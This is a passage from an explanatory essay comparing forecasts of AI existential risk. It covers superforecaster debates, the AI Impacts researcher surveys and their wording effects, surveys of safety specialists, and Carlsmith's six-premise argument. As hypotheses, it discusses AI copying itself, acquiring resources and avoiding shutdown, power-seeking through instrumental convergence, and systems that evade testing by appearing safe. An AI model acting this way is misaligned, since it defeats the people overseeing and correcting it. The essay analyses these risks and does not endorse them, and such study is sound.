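and averaged the two possible distances, weighted by their probabilities. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's crux scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe would score 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% of a perfect answer. That may sound poor, but it is about as good as the questions that the concerned group found most informative.

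A question about something alarming can score zero if the answer would not change a participant's forecast. In its notes to the project's data, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a participant who puts the chance of AI doom at 3% and the chance of a certain level of harmful cyberattacks by 2030 at 15%, but whose estimate of doom would stay at 3% whether or not the attacks happened.

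One sceptic's estimate of one in a hundred million also broke the rule that possible future estimates must average out to the present one. The sceptic thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Realising that the estimate was therefore too low, the sceptic multiplied it by ten.

The following are some of the questions and the groups' median answers, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second. (Each number is a separate median, so the rows do not have to average back to a group's overall estimate.)

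| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Existential catastrophe if it does | Existential catastrophe if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
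| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people on its own side would change their minds. If people whose judgement they trust became much more or less worried, participants would probably take it as a sign that something important had happened, rather than simply follow the crowd. They did not trust the other side in the same way. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their estimate at all.

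The list in the mathematics question included the Millennium Prize problems that were unsolved in 2023. The sceptics' estimate of the chance that AI would solve a problem on the list by 2030 was twice the concerned group's. They were also slightly more confident that AI would soon write long programs without bugs, so a low opinion of AI's abilities can't fully explain their low estimates of the risk. Going by the medians, an AI solution to one of these problems would hardly change either group's estimate of the risk, and if anything would slightly lower the concerned group's.

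The question that did most to bring opponents together was the first one in the table. It concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Out of 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, it was the best crux for 49. The organisers show how it works for one pair, to whom they give the names Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
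| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gives such a finding a 15% chance, and Yael gives it 31.5%. The organisers combine these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the present gap. On the organisers' logarithmic measure, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

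The expected effect is so small largely because of the averaging rule. If the chance of a finding is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, Yael's two possible estimates average back to 22.9%, and the gap should on average stay the same. It shrinks on average only to the extent that Blake is right to think a finding less likely, and even if Blake's 15% is exactly right, the expected gap is still 20.9 points. The sceptics can't be expected to narrow the gap much either, because someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a one-in-ten chance of later going above 1%.

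The actual effect could be larger than the expected one. If METR makes no such finding by 2030, the gap between Blake and Yael will shrink by about 15%, mainly because Yael will be less worried. If METR does make the finding, the median sceptic's estimate will rise tenfold, to 1%, but the gap between Blake and Yael will widen in percentage points.

The organisers also asked about each event separately. Several surprises in the same direction might move people much more than any one of them, so the 5% figure does not mean that events before 2030 will, together, barely reduce the disagreement.

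People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. In one hypothetical scenario, AI causes a disaster and then, within three years, a much bigger one. After considering this for ten minutes, the concerned participants gave a median probability of existential catastrophe following these disasters of 37%, well above their usual estimate. After an hour, their median was 17%, below their usual estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The group also did not expect new AI policies to change their views much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

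### The next thousand years

Both groups thought that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups disagreed about what would happen after it arrived, and how fast.

Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad, so these dates are not forecasts of when a catastrophe would happen.

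The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but human control for another 350 years. They argued that the last few per cent of tasks could take very long to automate, as with self-driving cars, that robots would lag behind software, and that AI developers might run out of useful training data. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave this outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

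At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI. These were extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and a fall in the median person's well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale, whether through misuse, accidents or the AI's own aims. The medians were as follows:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
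| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No such harm in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the chances of severe harm that Rosenberg and colleagues highlight, 40% according to the concerned group and 30% according to the sceptics. The groups might be even closer, since the sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, though a sum of medians is only a rough guide.

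This is a partial agreement at best. Respondents also estimated the risk of each harm separately for the period before 2100, and the sceptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to less than 0.1%, compared with about 15% for the concerned group. Most of the risk the sceptics saw this century came from futures in which people survive but are miserable, for instance under AI-assisted surveillance. They thought such futures more likely than the concerned group did. The thousand-year figures combine all the harms, so they don't show how much of the sceptics' later risk is extinction.

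The concerned participants were also more hopeful, giving a 38% chance to a future in which people use powerful AI widely and the median person's well-being is above 8 out of 10. The sceptics gave it 13.5%. They thought a middling future, with well-being between 4 and 8, was most likely, at 25.5%. They seem to have expected AI to cause less change, whether good or bad.

The two groups differed in the same way on economic growth. The concerned group's median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, while the sceptics' was 2%. Every concerned forecast was higher than every sceptical one. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. It would make ten of them more worried about existential catastrophe and eight less worried, and would not change the views of four.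 Some thought explosive growth would show how powerful AI had become, while others thought it would show that people could keep powerful AI under control.

The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would pursue. Many concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without anyone able to interfere. If so, AIs with very different goals would all have a reason to take control from people. Most sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no evidence that it was likely. One thought that an AI might just as readily do pure mathematics. Others argued that deception and violence have serious drawbacks, and that a system trained on human data would pick up human values.

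A concerned participant replied that a system can imitate people's behaviour without thinking as they do, and might then act quite differently in situations unlike its training. The same participant doubted that a cautious, restricted AI would be enough, since somebody would eventually build an unrestricted one that the cautious AI might be too limited to stop.

### Long arguments and historical precedent

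Rosenberg and colleagues thought the disagreements about AI reflected a more general one about how to predict something that has never happened. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they differed on which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years would be wiped out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would continue to live safely alongside something much more intelligent than themselves.

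A concerned participant, called Teshi in the report, noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five items, and each item has an even chance given the ones before it, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives a 3% chance of survival. The arithmetic is equally sound, so nearly all of the difference comes from which outcome a person treats as the default.

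History can support either default, depending on the precedents chosen. The sceptics were thinking of failed predictions that technology would transform or wreck society, such as those about the Y2K computer bug, while the concerned group was thinking of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. One concerned participant, who had relied on the fate of other human species after the rise of *Homo sapiens*, lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding evidence that this record was less bleak than expected. This was one of the few cases in the project where a fact about the world, other than the latest news, changed somebody's estimate.

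Rosenberg and colleagues observed that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about why. One asked whether the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only on AI might be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another argued, more charitably, that sceptics can simply point to the past because nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, whereas anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, and the explanation will naturally have several steps.

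A third commenter thought this was probably true but did not help the concerned side. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. If intelligent people with excellent forecasting records are not persuaded by such an argument, that is strong evidence that it isn't good enough to be an exception. The commenter also suspected AI safety researchers of bias, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

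The concerned side's best reply is that their argument is short. One participant argued in the final survey that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. On this view, it is the sceptics who need a complicated explanation of how regulation, technical fixes and luck will combine to keep it harmless.

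The third commenter's argument seems to me to count heavily against the highest estimates, such as 55%, but gives much less support to one as low as 0.12%. If arguments of this kind fail 98 times out of 100, that still leaves 2%. To justify a much lower estimate, sceptics need further reasons, for example that AI will take too long to become dangerous or would have no motive to hunt down the last survivors. These may well be good reasons, but they are also theoretical claims about an unprecedented situation.

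## Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety specialists

The 2022 tournament had about 30 AI experts, and the 2023 debate had only 22 participants. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked thousands of published AI researchers similar questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median probability they give for human extinction or a similarly bad outcome is usually 5%. AI safety specialists give much higher estimates, with medians between 10% and 30% depending on the survey.

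The results of the 2024 round did not seem to be out by early December 2026, though Katja Grace, who has led every round, wrote in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that they were coming soon. The latest published answers are therefore from October 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then.

### Whom AI Impacts asked

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 people, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a journal version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) followed in October 2025. The 2022 round had 738 respondents and covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In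 2023, respondents from those two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the broader sample probably did not distort comparisons between the years.

Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told them to assume that such machines will eventually exist and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. One in ten respondents gave it at least 25%.

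Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

### The experiment on wording

AI Impacts also asked more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, which differed in the cause or deadline they specified.

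| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents asked the general question about AI advances causing human extinction gave a lower median and mean probability than those asked about failure to control AI. The general question includes everything in the control question, because if humans fail to control an advanced AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused human extinction. A consistent person must therefore give the general question at least as high a probability. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual's answers can be checked for consistency. But AI Impacts assigned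 the questions at random, so the groups should have had nearly the same opinions, and the group with the general question should have had the higher median and mean.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points on the general question and 26 on the control question, so the standard error of the difference between the means is

√(23²/1321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points

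The difference is 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per question, had the same pattern. The median answer to the general question was 5% and the mean was 15.7%, compared with 10% and 20.5% for the control question.

The doubling of the median makes the effect look bigger than it is. People like round numbers, and hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once the share of people answering 10% or more passes half. Here that share went from 47% to 51%, a difference of about one person in 25.

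A likely cause is the conjunction fallacy, described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a detailed story seems more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. In one of their examples, people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The control question mentions how the disaster comes about, which may make extinction easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read it as a conditional question about how likely extinction would be if humans could not control advanced AI. A higher answer to that question is consistent, because it excludes the futures in which people stay in control.

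The mean was slightly lower with the 100-year deadline than without it, as it should be, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, the means imply that almost 90% of the risk falls within the next 100 years. That would make sense if respondents expected very capable AI soon, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Alternatively, they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

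The researchers' dates were inconsistent. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked some of them about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. It is hard to see how machines could be better than people at every task for 69 years without being able to do every job.

The means are also inconsistent. Only the question with five outcomes had respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should, if anything, raise the estimated risk. Yet its mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the mean across the three extinction questions was about 17%, from largely the same people. Some respondents may not have considered disempowerment extremely bad, which could explain part of the gap. The format probably matters more, because dividing 100% among five outcomes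 makes people think about the good ones too and leaves less probability for extinction.

Changing a question's format can nearly halve the mean answer, and changing its wording can double the median. Small differences between surveys therefore mean very little. For example, the 5% from AI researchers and the 3% from the tournament's AI experts are not evidence of a disagreement. The tournament's question covered a narrower outcome, and it had so few AI experts that the 95% confidence interval for their estimate ran from 0.49% to 10%, as Grace and colleagues report.

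### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The main AI Impacts result, 5%, is AI researchers' estimate of the chance of either human extinction or a future in which humans survive under the permanent control of machines. AI Impacts never asked about extinction alone. A researcher who gives 1% to extinction and 19% to survival under machine control should answer 20%, as should one who gives 19% to extinction and 1% to survival under machine control, so their answers would not show that they disagree about how likely humans are to survive.

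Extinction could account for nearly all of the probability a respondent gave, or almost none of it. Grace and colleagues point out that the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment had median answers similar to the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or disempowerment. They may be right, but this doesn't separate the probability of extinction from that of disempowerment.

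The word "disempowerment" is also more open to interpretation than "extinction". A human dictator who uses AI to stay in power forever would disempower nearly everyone, but arguably not the human species. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether to count such cases.

### The dispute over the response rate

About 1,600 invitations bounced, and 15% of the remaining 18,459 people responded. People who fear AI may have been more willing to take part.

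AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal. A review of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but larger surveys tend to have lower rates, and one sent to more than 20,000 people can expect about 10%. This is a good answer to the criticism that the survey was badly run, but the sample could still be heavily biased if the 85% who did not respond think differently.

Nonrespondents would not have to differ much from respondents to change the headline median of 5%. In the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and 42% gave it less. If the researchers AI Impacts contacted were evenly divided between these two groups, response rates of about 17% among the more worried half and about 13% among the less worried half would produce the same split. Any larger difference in response rates would put the true median below 5%. Differences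 of this size do occur between groups. Women, for instance, responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, although they were only about a tenth of the population and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions.

AI Impacts took several precautions against this kind of bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People who opened the survey could view three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% left at this stage, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. One of the questions on extinction came near the end, so few people can have left in protest at them.

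The best evidence against bias comes from respondents who had given the subject little thought, because they are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times, gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

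This rules out the theory that a small group of worried activists produced the 5% median. It is weaker evidence that there was no bias at all, because the median is a blunt measure. It was 5% for both the general question and the one with a 100-year deadline, although noticeably fewer people gave 10% or more to the latter. These respondents are the least likely to be biased because they have hardly thought about the question, but that is also a reason not to give their answers much weight. Some may have written 5% to mean a much smaller chance.

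People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%. Thinking about AI risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. (The 2024 preprint also contains a much more dramatic comparison, in which 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%. That cannot be right, because the preprint gives the same group's median for that outcome as 5%.)

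However, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, so representing them fully might have raised the survey's estimates slightly.

Other people declined to take the survey because they disliked it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to answer. Based on a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts thinks opinions like Dietterich's could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though it suspects the true figure is lower. If all of these people would have given estimates below 5%, and the remaining non-respondents were like the respondents, the share of researchers below 5% would rise from 42% to 47%, and the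 median would still be 5%.

Other surveys suggest the true figure could well be lower. Grace and colleagues mention one from 2019, in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML to divide 100% among the same five outcomes. The response rate was higher, at 20%, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. A true median of 2% or 3% in 2023 would not be very surprising. That would still be several times the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in the tournament, though "extremely bad" is a broader outcome than the one they forecast.

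### Whether the questions were leading

Dietterich complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Asking about extinction does imply that it is a serious possibility, and a respondent with no settled opinion might hesitate to write zero.

AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. It adds that all four of its questions about extinction-like outcomes got medians of 5% or 10%. But because all four questions mention extinction, the similar medians can't show whether mentioning it raises the answers.

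The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation avoided this problem by asking over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" According to the centre's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggest that researchers are not concerned about this threat. AI Impacts criticises the survey for its 4% response rate, among other things.

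The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance but thinks AI is almost certain to spread false information widely may well name false information as their biggest worry. AI Impacts' own respondents had similar priorities. When it asked how much concern eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years, 86% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other item. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals was not among the top five. The UCL survey is good evidence of what concerns researchers, but it did not collect probability estimates.

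Another objection is that AI Impacts did not specify how AI would kill or disempower everyone, although its question about control hints at a mechanism. Respondents could therefore give a number without having a particular chain of events in mind, and some of their other answers suggest that many did. AI Impacts listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent thought only one of them, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not. That trait is central to one of the best-known arguments that AI could cause extinction. In addition, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

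AI Impacts gave researchers a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of the researchers surveyed, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Many researchers apparently think that AI risk deserves some concern, but that the public is concerned for bad reasons.

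Grace does not defend the 5% as an accurate forecast. In the *FAQ*, she says the survey is useful mainly for correcting the common assumption that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction. The survey is strong evidence against that assumption, because even if every researcher who did not respond thought the risk was zero, more than 1,500 published AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

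### Changes from 2016 to 2023

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% to 10%, and the share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% to 70%. Both changes were complete or nearly complete by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

Over the following year, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the mean probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and their answers to the questions about extinction hardly changed. These researchers' estimates of the risk therefore don't depend mainly on how soon they expect powerful AI.

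AI researchers' opinion at the end of 2026 may differ from their answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. When that survey asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions and may have sampled different groups, so their results do not measure a trend.

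### AI safety specialists

Surveys of specialists are much smaller, and their organisers choose whom to invite by employer, reputation or attendance at an event. Three of them asked for probabilities:

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 invited | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 invited | A drastically less valuable future, because of too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
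| Bensinger, May 2021 | The same 44 | A drastically less valuable future, because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Rob Bensinger ran the 2021 survey while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI. The survey went to MIRI's research team, to people who had recently left OpenAI, and to staff working on long-term AI questions at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. The 2020 survey went to people from a longer list of organisations, several of which also work on policy or on other risks.

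Bensinger's respondents gave higher estimates than the 2020 respondents, even though the 2020 question also covered the misuse of AI and so should have drawn higher estimates than Bensinger's question about deployers' intentions. One reason is that five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were from MIRI, compared with one of 43 in 2020. The median answer to the question about deployers' intentions was 70% among MIRI respondents and 26% among those from the other named organisations.

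Bensinger suggested that the answer format also made a difference. The 2020 survey offered a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Bensinger asked for a number instead. But respondents knew who was asking, and some had seen Bensinger argue on a public forum that the risk was high, so they may have felt some pressure to agree.

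Bensinger described the bad outcome as a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and people interpreted this phrase differently. Bensinger later said that losing 10% of all the galaxies humanity could ever reach would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Others in the discussion thought the term should mean losing most of the future's value. One respondent pointed out that the phrase could describe either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that might have been far better, and answered with a compromise between the two. Another answered 50% to the question about deployers' intentions, but said the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

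The 30% is therefore not an estimate of extinction. A respondent could expect humans to flourish for millions of years and still answer yes if they thought a better-designed AI would have led to something much greater.

People who work in AI safety can misjudge their colleagues' views. Before the survey, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a disaster caused by unsolved safety problems. Nineteen respondents named one of these organisations and described themselves as safety or strategy researchers, and 11 of them (58%) gave more than a 10% chance on the question closest to that prediction.

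The 2026 survey is more recent and has a clearer outcome, but its question did not mention AI, so the answers cover every cause. Most respondents probably see AI as the main danger, but at least one attributed most of their probability to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. If the respondents answered consistently, the median of 25% is therefore an upper limit on the group's estimate for AI alone.

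Respondents also defined disempowerment differently. One did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while on average they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing an AI takeover. If some of them counted a permanent human dictatorship as disempowerment, part of the 25% has little to do with AI escaping human control.

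The summit was invitation-only, and the organisers published only the answers of those who gave permission. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and guessed that it represented only about 30% of thinking in the field. An organiser agreed that the invitations favoured that outlook. Others said that some groups were missing or underrepresented, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. Some of the missing people are less worried than the average attendee and others are more worried, so it is unclear whether a broader sample would have raised or lowered the median.

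The lowest answer from any of the 59 AI safety specialists was 5%, the same as the AI researchers' median in 2023. Greater familiarity with the subject could explain part of this difference, but it seems to explain only a small part, since AI Impacts found a median of 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject. More of the difference probably comes from career choice, since worried people are more likely to go into AI safety.

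AI researchers are also self-selected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of them may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Researchers who thought their work had a one-in-four chance of causing human extinction might choose other work. Safety specialists are self-selected in the opposite direction, and there is no obvious way to average the two groups' answers into an unbiased expert opinion.

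### An audience at Harvard

A small study from March 2026 shows how strong self-selection can be. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and one of the book's two authors, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, led a discussion afterwards. Both before and after the event, 89 people answered AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment.

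Before Soares spoke, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median. Afterwards it was in the 60–80% range.

Some of the difference from the 2023 survey comes from changes to the question. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and had them choose from seven ranges, with 40–60% in the middle. AI systems had also become much more capable since 2023. But people who attend an evening event with that title are likely to be worried already, whatever they know about AI. Before the talk, people's familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to their estimates of the risk.

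## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and the forecasters who tested it

Surveys collect probabilities but little of the reasoning behind them, so they seldom show where people who are worried about AI disagree with people who aren't. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith split one version of the argument for worry into six premises and assigned each a probability. Multiplying these gave about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded the 2023 debate. Two groups of skilled forecasters have since studied his report. One group's estimate was about 1%, while nearly everyone in the other put the chance of humanity's disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more.

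### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, meaning AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do if they gained power over people.

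Like many of the concerned participants in the 2023 debate, Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence. An APS system whose objectives are slightly wrong may have a reason to acquire power nobody meant it to have, and to stop people from taking it back. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability of all premises so far |
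| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
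| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for premise 5 is the chance of disempowerment in a world where the first four premises have come true. Much of the later argument about this method is about how well people can imagine such a world.

Carlsmith assigns 65% to premise 1, a forecast of AI progress that he does not defend, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He assigns 80% to premise 2 because planning and an understanding of the world seem useful for so many jobs. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do those jobs just as well.

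Carlsmith found premise 3 the hardest to judge. Developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives the systems end up with. But a system only needs to be safe in the situations it will actually meet, and its developers can restrict what it can do. Testing should also expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they are good at pretending to be safe.

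If premise 3 is true, dangerous systems are tempting to use, and Carlsmith expected the least careful developers to use them and the others to follow for fear of being left behind. The main reason to doubt premise 4 is that smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings. Premise 5 requires a far bigger failure. By Carlsmith's figures, $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion without causing people to lose control of the world. But if AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite the warnings, people are evidently not handling the problem well.

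Premise 6 is largely a question of values. Carlsmith follows Toby Ord in using "existential catastrophe" to mean the loss of humanity's potential. He gives the premise 95%, which leaves 5% for the slim possibility that AI systems that took over would create a good future.

### What the 5% measures

Carlsmith's estimate is 14% after four steps, 5.4% after five and 5.1% after all six. The 14% is the probability of a very expensive disaster from which humanity may fully recover.

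Hadshar compared the 2022 tournament's forecasts with earlier ones, listing Carlsmith's 14% under AI catastrophe and the 5% under AI extinction, with footnotes on the definitions. These categories differ from what Carlsmith estimated. The tournament defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, but premise 4 could come true without any. The 5% doesn't require extinction either, because Carlsmith lists extinction as only one way AI systems might disempower people. They might also gain power peacefully, for instance by supplying valuable goods and services. Carlsmith gives no separate probability for extinction.

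In another respect the 5% is too narrow, because it leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI and those in which AI systems go wrong without seeking power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking alone, to cover cases that don't fit all six premises. The figure was also unstable. Low values for every premise gave about 1% and high values gave about 40%, while Carlsmith's own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood.

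In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% without publishing new probabilities for the premises. Faster AI progress alone can't account for the change. Raising premise 1 to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 7.9%, and raising premise 2 to 100% as well gives 9.9%. So Carlsmith must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, or made a larger allowance for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. A reader in late 2026 who regards premise 1 as nearly certain, but changes nothing else, would raise the original estimate by about half.

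### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, the company that runs the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. In September 2022, 21 of them, ten labelled as AI experts, worked through the premises alone. They then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could make a final revision in May 2023. These are the medians:

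| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
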